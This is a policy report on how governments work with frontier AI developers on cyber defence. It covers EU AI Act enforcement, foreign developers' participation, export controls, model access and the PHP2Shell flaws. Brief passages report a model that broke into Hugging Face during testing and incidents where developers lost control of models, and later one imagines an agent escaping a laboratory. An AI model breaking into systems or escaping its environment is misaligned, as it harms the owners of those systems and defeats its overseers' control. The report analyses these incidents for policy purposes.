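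On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The panel can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, so its members could call for closer scrutiny of a developer even if the Commission's staff are busy.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission could open them in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has therefore not found either company at fault, and Bloomberg did not name its sources for the reported plans.

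### Does the law reach tests inside a company?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the European policy think tank cep, argues that this exemption leaves a regulatory gap. In its view, the model in the Hugging Face case was unreleased and the test was internal, while the duty to report serious incidents applies to developers of models already on the market.

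But OpenAI was testing two models. It said the unreleased one was chiefly responsible. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had reporting duties for it, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) also concludes that OpenAI had to report this incident, but warns that future ones may escape the duty. Herbosch sits on the Scientific Panel, so the AI Office is likely to hear this view.

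According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. If the courts accepted this argument, it would set a useful precedent for the Commission by extending the Act to the stage when a developer first learns what a model can do. Lawyers doubt that the Act goes that far. A developer that used only unreleased models in its next test would have a stronger defence than OpenAI has now.

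Until a court decides, the Commission has good reason to keep talking to developers informally. If a developer kept a model like Mythos Preview in the laboratory and found that it could attack power grids, the Act might not require a report, and officials would depend on the company choosing to tell them. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, see this dependence as a reason for stronger information-sharing requirements.

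### What the Commission wants from developers besides compliance

Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. On 7 July 2026, the Commission presented an action plan meant to make such access less ad hoc (Euronews, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*). The Commission and ENISA will write a "blueprint" for giving European organisations access to advanced models for cyber defence. Executive Vice-President Virkkunen said it will help developers and their customers decide who gets access and on what terms (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*).

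The Commission also promised a secure platform by the end of 2026 where it could test how safely models handle defensive work in sectors such as energy, health and finance. A separate campaign will help maintainers of important open-source projects fix the projects' most serious flaws.

The blueprint addresses who should get access, which Anthropic decided alone when it chose its Project Glasswing partners. A hospital in Portugal could cite agreed European criteria instead of hoping that an American company would select it. But Virkkunen described the blueprint as support for developers and customers, and did not mention any duty to grant access. The EU can use the AI Act to block a dangerous model much more easily than to get a developer to offer a useful one in Europe.

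The Commission is asking for Anthropic's help while it considers investigating the company. Anthropic is used to this double role in the United States. The two roles may be easier to combine in Brussels, because the Commission's complaint is about how the company tests its models, and an investigation would not have to stop ENISA from using the models.

It is unclear whether Italy, France, Spain or the Netherlands runs a standing table with frontier developers. The AI Office in Brussels enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities deal with most other AI systems. At a national table, a developer would therefore be talking to officials who cannot fine it over a frontier model. Those officials could still pass on what they heard, so the developer would want to agree on confidentiality first. France has an additional reason to host such talks because Mistral, Europe's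 best-known developer, is based there.

### Candour under the threat of a fine

The Commission normally has five years to fine a company for a violation, but inviting the company to a structured dialogue restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. A developer therefore has to treat even a friendly invitation as a possible step towards a penalty, and will probably send lawyers along with its engineers.

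The rules on documents could discourage third parties too. If a company voluntarily supplies information for a case against a developer, it agrees that the developer may get access to the case file. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the documents unredacted, but they may not pass them on to the developer. A security firm might therefore hesitate to volunteer what it knows about a developer that is also its customer. The Commission's rules contain no limit on regulatory use like the one in the American information-sharing act of 2015.

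Euractiv suggests that OpenAI reads the phrase "serious incident" narrowly, since it reported the Hugging Face break-in but not the RubyGems case. This is weak evidence that fines discourage openness, because the RubyGems and wiki incidents happened in the spring, before the Commission could fine anyone, and outside researchers had to reveal both. Apart from fear of fines, a company can also keep quiet to protect its reputation, or because its own monitoring missed the problem.

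Enforcement may even give companies a reason to attend, since Virkkunen's account of the August requests suggests that developers in close contact with the Commission could avoid a formal demand. But they also have to provide useful answers, and the documents OpenAI and Anthropic provided voluntarily did not satisfy the AI Office. The Commission has also tried to make companies less afraid to report incidents by making clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This reassurance would be more convincing if the Commission also promised lower fines for companies that report early.

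The effect of fines probably depends on the kind of information. They should work well for facts that the Commission knows to ask about, such as how a company isolates its test environments, because a false or incomplete answer becomes expensive. They work less well for early suspicions, such as when an engineer thinks, based on only a few test results, that the next model will be much better at attacking industrial control systems. No law clearly requires a report at that point, and a company that fears an investigation has little reason to volunteer one.

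Germany's institute could be a good place to raise such suspicions if it stays out of enforcement. That would require the government to set out in writing what the institute may pass on to the Bundesnetzagentur and the Commission. A reasonable rule would keep technical discussions confidential except in cases of immediate danger. Without a written rule, developers would have to trust two agencies under two ministries to keep these discussions separate from the regulators' work.

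## Whether foreign developers can take part formally

Most states that want a cooperation table have to invite developers from abroad, because the leading ones are almost all American or Chinese. The convening state's law rarely prevents them from joining. Japan's cyber response law has no nationality requirement, and a German ministry could sign a memorandum with an American company. Yet no government has publicly named a foreign developer as a member of a table established by statute. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take part abroad under less formal arrangements, and their home government has more than once decided what they could offer there.

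### Five forms of participation

| Form | What holds the developer to it | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Member under a statute | Duties in the convening state's law | Japan's council, which no AI developer has publicly joined |
| Signatory of a memorandum | A text that both sides agreed, usually without legal force | South Korea's science ministry and Anthropic |
| Invited guest | Courtesy, and perhaps a non-disclosure agreement | Anthropic's briefing for Japan's governing party; Britain's call for partners in Cyber Shield |
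| Participant through a local subsidiary | The table's own rules, and local law as it applies to the subsidiary | Japan's working group on AI threats to finance |
| Indirect participant through the home government | Whatever the two governments arrange | Japan's negotiations over Mythos |

Some cases combine several forms. Britain's pre-release access rests on agreements with individual companies, so it is closest to a memorandum. The EU's forum is for signatories of the code of practice. Developers sign the code voluntarily, but the AI Act binds them whether or not they sign.

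The Japanese working group comes closest to giving foreign developers a regular seat. Okasaka reports that its members include the Japanese units of Anthropic and OpenAI, and that Mizuho Financial Group chaired its first meeting on 14 May. Practitioners use the group to agree on what the threats are and work out responses, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Working Group under the “Public-Private Coordination Meeting on Strengthening Cybersecurity Measures* (2026). A local subsidiary is useful because its staff work in the same time zone and answer to Japanese law. But the people who can change a model's safeguards or search its logs probably work in California, so the subsidiary's staff may have to ask head office before promising anything.

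Japan has also dealt with developers through Washington. On 12 May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, that Japan would get access to Mythos, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI told her it would offer its GPT-5.5-Cyber model to certain Japanese financial institutions under a memorandum and "in coordination with the U.S. government", according to her account, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *OpenAI* (2026). Kumar's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access* (2026) reports that India also negotiated with both Anthropic and the US government.

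### Clearances and secrecy duties

Tables that discuss intelligence require participants to have security clearances, which governments mostly reserve for their own citizens. A foreign developer can partly solve this by sending local staff. However, the US directive of June 2026 barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from accessing Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A Japanese engineer with a Japanese clearance could have attended a meeting in Tokyo about Mythos 5 but could not have used the model. If the NSA goes ahead with its reported plan to require US clearances for AI work on cryptography, this problem could become permanent in that field, because very few people hold clearances from two governments.

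Governments can avoid the problem by removing the secrets before they share a warning, as Japan does for infrastructure operators outside its council. This is enough to tell a developer which techniques to look for, but it works badly in a joint investigation, where the developer may need to know exactly which account or server the intelligence service is watching.

Secrecy duties can also conflict with a developer's obligations at home. Members of the Japanese council must answer its questions unless they have a good reason to refuse. Suppose Anthropic had been a member this autumn, when it was consulting the US government about what to disclose about the encryption weaknesses it had found. The council could have asked for the documents, and Anthropic would have had to argue that a request from the US government was a good reason to withhold them. Conversely, a developer that learns at the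 council about a group attacking Japanese banks may not be free to warn an American bank that the same group is targeting.

A membership agreement could prevent many of these conflicts by listing the authorities with which a developer may share what it learns, though it could not release the developer from a binding order in its home country.

### Export controls

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the June ban in a letter to Anthropic, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic received it at 5:21 pm and had to comply at once. The letter did not detail the government's security concern. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, according to TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

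In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls that check users' nationality. Such controls would let a developer keep serving its American customers during the next ban. This would help the developer but might hurt allies, because Washington has a reason to back down quickly when American customers lose a model too.

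TNW reports that export experts told Reuters the legal basis was shaky, since customers use a model remotely and the developer does not ship it anywhere. Commerce lifted the control after 18 days but kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). A convening state therefore has to plan for another interruption, whatever its agreement with the developer provides. The June directive concerned access to the models, so a general briefing about their dangers was probably still allowed, though a cautious lawyer might have advised against a detailed technical one.

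### Liability

An American developer has less legal protection when it shares information with a foreign government. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share threat information with the federal government or with "non-federal entities", and its definition of that term excludes foreign governments. The Act shields a developer from lawsuits over an attack report sent to CISA through the proper channel, but not over the same report sent to the Japanese or German government.

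The convening states offer little to make up for this. Japan's council offers no protection from liability, and the European Commission could use a developer's report in an investigation. A convening state could pass a law limiting liability, but it could not stop a customer from suing the developer in California. The developer could instead report to CISA and let the agency inform its foreign partners. This is safer for the company but slower, and the US government would decide what to pass on.

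### States that had to wait

A state that does not get a model rarely learns exactly why, so it is hard to tell how much the home government influenced the decision and how much was the developer's own choice. Several cases from 2026 give some indication.

| Who wanted access | Model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| India | Mythos | In talks by April; began building its own testing capability by July |
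| British government | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Sought an exemption from the June ban and reportedly did not get one |
| Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) | Mythos 5.1 | No access before the launch on 1 September |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Mythos, later Mythos 5 | Offer by early June; testing Mythos 5 by 10 September |
| ENISA | Mythos 5.1 | No access as of mid-September |

ENISA's wait is the best documented. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for the agency to get access. Parliament's internal market committee also invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined because the invitation came too late, according to TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. After Anthropic made its offer, the two sides had to agree on arrangements for "secure access", Agence Europe reported. They also discussed how much access the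 company could have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The American ban then interrupted the process. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA eventually got the model for defensive use only.

The ban accounted for less than three weeks of the EU's wait of more than three months. It probably delayed the EU for longer than that, since Techzine reports that Mythos 5 stayed with approved American organisations after the ban ended. But the developer's attitude mattered too. ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because OpenAI had released Astra to the public, while Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners.

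Britain's experience is similar. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of a British exemption from the June ban. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relayed a report that the other G7 allies would not get the models either. This evidence is weak, and the refusals mattered only until Washington lifted the ban for everyone.

The case of Mythos 5.1 is more serious. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times called it the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch, and reported that comparable American organisations did receive the model. Anthropic gave no public explanation. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, expected more such cases and called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two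 years "unserious". AISI did get access to GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week, which suggested he was too pessimistic, but the White House's request later in September showed that his worry about American policy was well founded.

India asked Anthropic to host its models inside the country because it was worried about its security and its legal control over sensitive data, Business Today (2026) reported. In late June the US government assured India that India would keep its access to advanced AI, according to OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026). By early July India's IT ministry had nevertheless decided to build its own capability to test critical software instead of waiting for Mythos 5, Gupta (2026) reported in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*.

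Other states had less difficulty. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told Global News that its government joined Project Glasswing on 2 June through the national cyber centre. Canada had no formal table with Anthropic. Its close intelligence relationship with the United States may have helped, but ENISA received its offer at about the same time, so the agreement on terms probably explains the different outcomes.

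### The case for a formal seat

Formal membership makes clear what a developer and a government owe each other. An agreement can name a contact who is available at any hour, say how quickly the developer must search its logs, and set a penalty for leaking what another member said. A developer that attends as a guest has no such duties, and officials who depend on its goodwill may hesitate to ask difficult questions.

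Formal membership also lasts longer than personal contacts. Japan's former cyber security minister, Masaaki Taira, knows American developers and is confident that they would help in an emergency, but such contacts can be lost when ministers or company staff leave their jobs. A seat with written duties passes to their successors.

Published rules also help a state treat applicants equally. A new developer can see how to join, and a small hospital can see how to apply for a model that the large banks already have. Anthropic's reaction to the June ban gives this argument some support. The company accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process in statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Having asked the US government for clear rules, it would find it hard to object to them from the Japanese government.

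One objection to formal participation is that it does not bind the developer's home government. A Japanese statute could oblige Anthropic to provide a model, but the US Commerce Department could still forbid it, and the company would obey the government that can harm it most. The statute might not bind Anthropic for long either, since Japan's council admits companies only with their consent. Formal participation also takes longer to arrange than a memorandum, which takes weeks and can cover many of the same points. Japan's council started seventeen months after the country adopted its law, and Anthropic announced and replaced Mythos Preview in that period.

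A seat would still be useful for everything that doesn't need US government permission, such as reports of attacks on Japanese targets. This is probably most of a table's daily work.

### The case against it

The most serious objection is that a foreign company would learn where a country is weak. Operators at a table may discuss which power stations run old software and how long they need to patch it. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. Even an ally's officials would want to be certain that nothing said at their table reached the people who plan such operations.

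Local hosting, which India wants, would only partly address this. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American service provider controls, even if the servers are abroad. The developer's safety measures can add to the exposure. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customer data for 30 days so that it can detect attempts to get around the model's safeguards. If a grid operator used Fable to check its code, the results could stay on Anthropic's systems for that time.

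Supporters of membership can answer that operators already take this risk whenever they use a foreign model, and that a formal agreement at least lets the state set conditions. The agreement could require developers to delete the data early, or let only named engineers see it. The state can also split the meetings, so that developers discuss threats and disclosure with everyone but leave before operators discuss their own weaknesses. That seems a good solution, although the developers would then know less about which systems need help.

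Critics also worry about dependence. TNW reported that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers that had built Fable 5 into their work lost it without warning when it went offline in June. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk" where critical infrastructure relies on one provider. A formal seat did not cause that dependence, but could deepen it if officials come to see one developer's product as the national solution. Seats for several developers would reduce the risk, though less so if all are American.

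Finally, a developer with a permanent seat could shape policy in its own favour, because it knows more about the danger than anyone else at the table and sells a remedy for it. Before deciding on purchases or regulation, officials could ask developers to leave. This rule is hard to apply because the officials may need the developers' help to understand what they are deciding. They could reduce this dependence by employing their own testers, as Britain does.

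These objections weigh heavily against letting developers hear everything, but much less against a seat limited to threat reports and coordinated disclosure.

### Chinese developers

Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. During the June ban, more than 80 cyber security leaders argued in an open letter that Anthropic's models were only slightly better than rivals such as China's Kimi 2.7, which remained freely available. They wanted the ban lifted, so they had a reason to play down the difference. But they were right that no government can switch off a model that defenders have already downloaded, and the same is true for attackers.

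No government has publicly named a Chinese developer as a participant in its cooperation table. A Chinese developer that releases open models would have less to report about misuse than Anthropic or OpenAI, because it can't see what people do with copies on their own machines. But it could offer a very valuable chance to test its models before release. A company can block an attacker's account or withdraw a model that it hosts, but it can't recall an open one, so a few weeks' warning would help defenders even more than it does with a hosted American model.

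Chinese law makes other kinds of cooperation difficult. Under rules in force since September 2021, companies must report vulnerabilities in their own network products to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also forbid people who find flaws from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If a Chinese model found a flaw in German software, its developer could give those details to the German maker but not to a table convened by Germany's cyber agency. The convening state would also worry about what the developer might have to tell the Chinese government about the meeting.

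Governments can talk to each other instead. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. If an agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese network, a quick message could keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack. Developers would take part only through their home governments. A third country whose hospitals the same agent had reached would get no warning through the channel unless one of the two governments passed it on. Chatham House thinks the AI race makes it hard for the two countries to agree on safety, so it may be wise to start with something as limited as incident reports.

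### Joint routes for smaller states

A small state has little to bargain with, but several states could negotiate together. At the G7 summit in June, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced AI. Omran Sharaf, a United Arab Emirates official, told Axios that partners should be included in the process so they can apply similar standards, instead of having controls imposed on them. Chatham House warned that a scheme for only certain countries would increase fears of a gap between those with access and those without.

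G7 digital ministers returned to the subject at an online meeting on 20 October. France, as chair, published a statement calling for a coordinated approach to sharing information about the risks of frontier models and incidents involving them, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). The ministers also discussed how developers could reduce risks before releasing a model.

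The statement mentions the option of a dedicated high-level group. The G7 already has four groups that deal with parts of the problem: a digital and technology group, a group of national cyber agencies, a group of financial supervisors' cyber experts, and a diplomatic group on cyber issues. An AI-driven attack on payment systems could concern all four. A dedicated group would make it easier for them to coordinate, especially in a serious and fast-moving case. But the ministers did not decide to set it up, and the statement provides only for voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts.

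The G7 also has few members. South Korea and India were among five guests at the October meeting, but they joined only the discussion on protecting young people online, not the one on AI security. More countries support the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative under which developers voluntarily report how they follow a code of conduct. By October, 31 organisations had filed reports under the revised system, up from 19 in the first round. These reports make companies easier to compare, but they are public and therefore unsuitable for warning of an unpatched flaw.

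Canada wants a more ambitious body. In September Solomon proposed an international "technology stability board" to evaluate models before release, and discussed it with his G7 counterparts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board, through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators coordinate their policies. The Financial Stability Board cannot issue binding rules, so a board with the same powers could not force a developer to hand over a model. It could still spare developers many separate requests from governments and give small countries test results they could not produce themselves.

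On 13 October Canada and the United Kingdom renewed an AI security partnership that dates from 2024. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) sets out three areas of work:

- compatible security standards
- more exchange of information, with sensitive reports going through Five Eyes channels
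- regular technical exchanges between the two countries' AI institutes, and possibly exchanges of staff and coordinated evaluations

Canada could gain a lot from this partnership, because AISI has better access to unreleased models than almost any other public body outside the United States. However, AISI's agreements with developers presumably restrict what it can share. The partnership also makes Canada more dependent on access that Britain lost for a time in September.

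The Five Eyes countries have the closest intelligence ties of any of these groups. In June, their cyber agencies jointly urged organisations to make AI tools part of their core business strategies to strengthen their defences, according to Global News' *Five Eyes issue ‘call to action’*. When the news appeared on 24 June, the American ban kept the other four countries from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. They could still follow the advice with other models, but even the closest allies of the United States had no assured access to its best ones.

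NATO has gone further in practice. Techzine reports that it is one of roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing. An alliance can negotiate once for all its members, and NATO already has staff with security clearances from many countries. For a small member with no AI institute of its own, working through NATO may be more realistic than setting up a national table, provided NATO can share what it finds.

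## What the tables have achieved and what limits them

The seven cases have produced many announcements but few results that outsiders can check. The chart below uses short names for the five functions of a cooperation table: threat information, vulnerabilities, pre-release access, defender access and crisis exercises. Italics mark functions that a government has announced but not yet shown in use.

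| Case | Legal basis | Convened by | Developers present | Functions | Documented results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | Act of Congress; voluntary membership | CISA | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA | Threat information, crisis exercises | Two exercises and a playbook |
| US: Gold Eagle and model tests | Executive order | Treasury, with the NSA and CISA | OpenAI and Anthropic for tests; Gold Eagle's members unnamed | *Vulnerabilities, pre-release access, defender access* | No figures |
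| US: Super Intelligence Force and the NSA | President's announcement | Director of national intelligence | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Vulnerabilities, *defender access* | Consultation before two developers disclosed encryption weaknesses |
| United Kingdom | Agreements with individual developers | AISI and the NCSC | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI | Pre-release access, defender access | Published model tests; over 1,000 potential flaws found and fixed in government systems |
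| Japan | Cyber response law for the council; ministers' decisions for the rest | National Cybersecurity Office, finance ministry | None known on the council; Anthropic and OpenAI in the finance group | Threat information, defender access | Access to Mythos; no count of flaws fixed |
| South Korea | Memorandums | Science ministry | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | *Threat information* | No figures |
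| EU and Germany | AI Act and a voluntary code | European Commission; two German agencies | OpenAI and other signatories of the code | Threat information, defender access | At least one incident report; ENISA's access to two leading models |

Britain has the best published record, but its results did not come from a forum, and the government could perhaps have bought the models it used in its pilots. The American collaborative did bring developers and agencies together, but it held its exercises before the current wave, and auditors later found that the country's automated sharing system depended heavily on one or two contributors.

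A table that has published no figures may still have done useful work in private. But some of the most prominent measures are still only promised, such as Britain's Cyber Shield and the European Commission's secure test platform. SC Media reported in July that Anthropic has committed to giving US officials advance access to threat intelligence.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. In October its developers had to repair two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that AI-assisted researchers had shown to be dangerous. *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), from the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that funds much of the work on the language, explains both. In the first, a request that reaches PHP's memory limit at a particular moment causes PHP to leave half-finished data behind and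 later treat it as valid, which corrupts its memory. On a common type of web server with default settings, an attacker without a password could use this to run any code. In the second, an error leaves PHP using memory that belonged to an earlier request.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer finds the first signs of the memory flaw, but the team can't settle on a fix |
| 30 July 2026 | The security firm Calif begins an audit through OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme |
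| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report how serious the flaw is |
| About 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The flaws' catalogue numbers begin circulating online |
| 21 October, early | The security firm Chainguard publishes software that contains the fix |
| 21 October, about 14:00 UTC | PHP releases the fixes, a day earlier than planned |
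| 22 October | Cloudflare has reported millions of attempted attacks |
| 27 October | CISA and researchers have confirmed successful attacks |

PHP's developers might have fixed the memory flaw two years earlier. In 2024 Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which funds open-source software, commissioned an audit of PHP, but a tight budget narrowed its scope, according to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). A developer noticed the flaw while fixing a problem the audit had found. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit it, and every possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs. The security team decided by consensus and had few people who knew that part of the code, so work stalled repeatedly, a delay the foundation calls "a structural failure".

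A table could not have made this engineering decision for the team. It might have found the team money or experienced engineers, but probably not while the flaw still looked theoretical.

Private programmes handled the discovery well, and a table would have added little at this stage. Calif reported a working attack 12 days after starting its audit. *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* (Krazit, 2026) describes the process as in some ways a model for cooperation between researchers and AI companies. Duplicate reports, which Gold Eagle's software is meant to remove, were useful here because the findings from Calif, OpenAI and the security firm Wiz together made the full danger clear.

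At the end of ten weeks of secrecy, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies spread after it deleted the original, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. The foundation brought the release forward by a day but could not publish at once because the fix was still being packaged. Chainguard, which like other distributors had received the fix in advance, then released it to its own customers before the agreed time. This let attackers study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it.

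Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of exploits had justified acting before the embargo ended. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argued that those reports did not hold up. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon observed an attempt four days before the fix, which gives Lorenc some support. Even so, Chainguard protected its own customers and left everyone else's at greater risk. The company also runs Athena, one of the industry's alternatives to Gold Eagle.

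A table could have helped most with this last stage. Months earlier, it could have settled who gets a fix early, who may change the release date and what happens to a company that breaks the agreement, and then rehearsed a leak. It could also have helped operators find their own PHP servers. InfoQ reports that on the day of the release, many operators were still working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had arrived.

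In September, a government could have asked hospitals to list their web software without saying why. Telling them about the flaw would have been riskier, because each additional person who knew could have leaked it. Calif and Chainguard were both insiders. It is unclear whether Gold Eagle, then three months old, played any part. The foundation's account of the discovery and repair covers its own staff, OpenAI, security firms and distributors.

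Government agencies acted once the flaws were public. On the evening of 20 October, CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's institutions, issued an advisory, *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), urging organisations to prepare for immediate patching and consider disconnecting exposed systems. The NSA and FBI issued a similar warning the next day, according to *Critical flaws in ubiquitous website software draw urgent warning from NSA, FBI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws* (Stanciuc, 2026) described several governments disconnecting their systems.

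On 27 October CISA gave federal agencies two days to deal with exploited PHP flaws (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). CISA can set such deadlines for federal agencies, but a cooperation table can't make a private company install a patch.

### How much damage did the preparation prevent?

The timing of the first attacks is clearer than their number. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) draws on decoy servers that a security firm runs to attract attackers. The decoys received the first suspicious requests about 16 hours before the fix was released, and a second type of attack began a little over two hours after the release. The decoys cannot be hacked with these flaws, so they show only that people tried. Cloudflare reported millions of attempts, according to *PHP flaws draw millions of hacking attempts amid global push for fixes*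 (DiMolfetta, 2026), but that figure also does not show how many attacks succeeded.

Jones (2026) reported in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that some attacks succeeded, but there was no wave of them. Whittaker (2026) concluded in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that defenders had largely averted mass website hacks. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security community had overreacted.

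The low damage doesn't settle the question, because good preparation and a flaw that is hard to exploit would have had much the same result. The haste was reasonable given what people knew at the time. In July, attackers had begun using a flaw in WordPress, the popular website software, about 90 minutes after its patch came out, according to UT Austin's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026).

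The repair is also far from complete. Greig cites an estimate by the security firm Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems may never be patched. The PHP project no longer updates versions older than 8.2, and at least 758,000 internet addresses were running those versions. A table that included web hosting companies could help reach the owners, but this would be slow, and new flaws keep appearing. On 19 November PHP patched seven more critical flaws, including one left by an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

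### An illustration: 1,000 flaws and 40 fixes a week

PHP's security team is a small group of volunteers and paid developers. According to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), the team published 15 vulnerabilities between 1 July and 14 October and closed 106 other reports as invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce, or about one vulnerability published and seven reports closed each week. AI models help sort the reports, but a person makes every decision and writes or reviews every patch, and the team still has a backlog.

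The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose AI finds 1,000 serious flaws in a country's essential software, and the maintainers can fix 40 a week:

1,000 flaws ÷ 40 fixes a week = 25 weeks

The last flaw is fixed after 25 weeks. If the finders follow the usual 90-day convention, they can publish details of almost half the flaws before a fix exists.

Suppose that attackers are especially likely to use 40 of the 1,000 flaws. If the maintainers work in random order, those 40 wait 13 weeks on average. If the maintainers start with them, they fix all 40 in the first week. Finding another 1,000 flaws would stretch the queue to 50 weeks without speeding up any repairs. Setting priorities therefore matters more than finding more flaws, at least while repair is the bottleneck. Searching still has some value, because attackers search too and may find flaws that defenders have missed.

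The calculation depends on somebody being able to pick out the right 40. In 2024 a sensible expert would probably have put PHP's memory flaw far down the list, since nobody knew how to exploit it. A table would have to revise its ranking whenever researchers find a new method of attack or an intelligence service learns what criminals are looking for.

### Voluntary attendance and commercial interests

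Because attendance is voluntary, a developer can stay away, or come and say nothing useful. Participants can also break an agreement when it suits them, as Chainguard did. Like the EU's fines, a legal duty to attend would probably do little to get developers to share early suspicions. A voluntary arrangement can still penalize a breach. The PHP project gives distributors its fixes early because it trusts them, and if a company breaks that trust, the project can leave it out next time. When a government needs to compel action, it can use its ordinary powers outside the table, as CISA did with the federal deadline.

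Another complaint, made by Jamie Dimon in his remark about arsonists, is that developers profit from defending against risks they create. However, the PHP flaws had been in the code for more than a decade. OpenAI also gave the PHP team access to Daybreak Red, a restricted tool for checking vulnerabilities, as part of its support for open-source maintainers.

But a model that helps a researcher develop an attack in 12 days could do the same for a criminal. The maintainers may also come to depend on a tool that OpenAI can withdraw or start charging for. A government can reduce the conflict of interest by having independent experts judge which services operators need. It would have to apply the same rule to security firms, which also sell protection.

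### Who sets the rules and who can check them

Large companies have an advantage in shaping the rules because governments already know them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee in June that policymakers should strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones. He argued in *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) that building on trusted relationships would be faster. That is a good argument in an emergency, but the approach also favours the companies that already have those relationships. A new developer might have to accept terms that its biggest competitors helped write.

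Large developers still belong at the table, but governments can balance their influence by inviting people who maintain widely used software. The PHP team knew why each possible repair would break something, which an agency could not easily have learned from an AI company. Volunteer maintainers can rarely afford to spend working days in government meetings, so the government should pay them for their time.

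Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the tables work. The companies have a real reason for it, since some material on AI and cyber threats could help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum therefore has experts review all its material on these threats before publication, according to its *AI-Cyber Workstream*. But secrecy can also hide slow repairs and wasted money.

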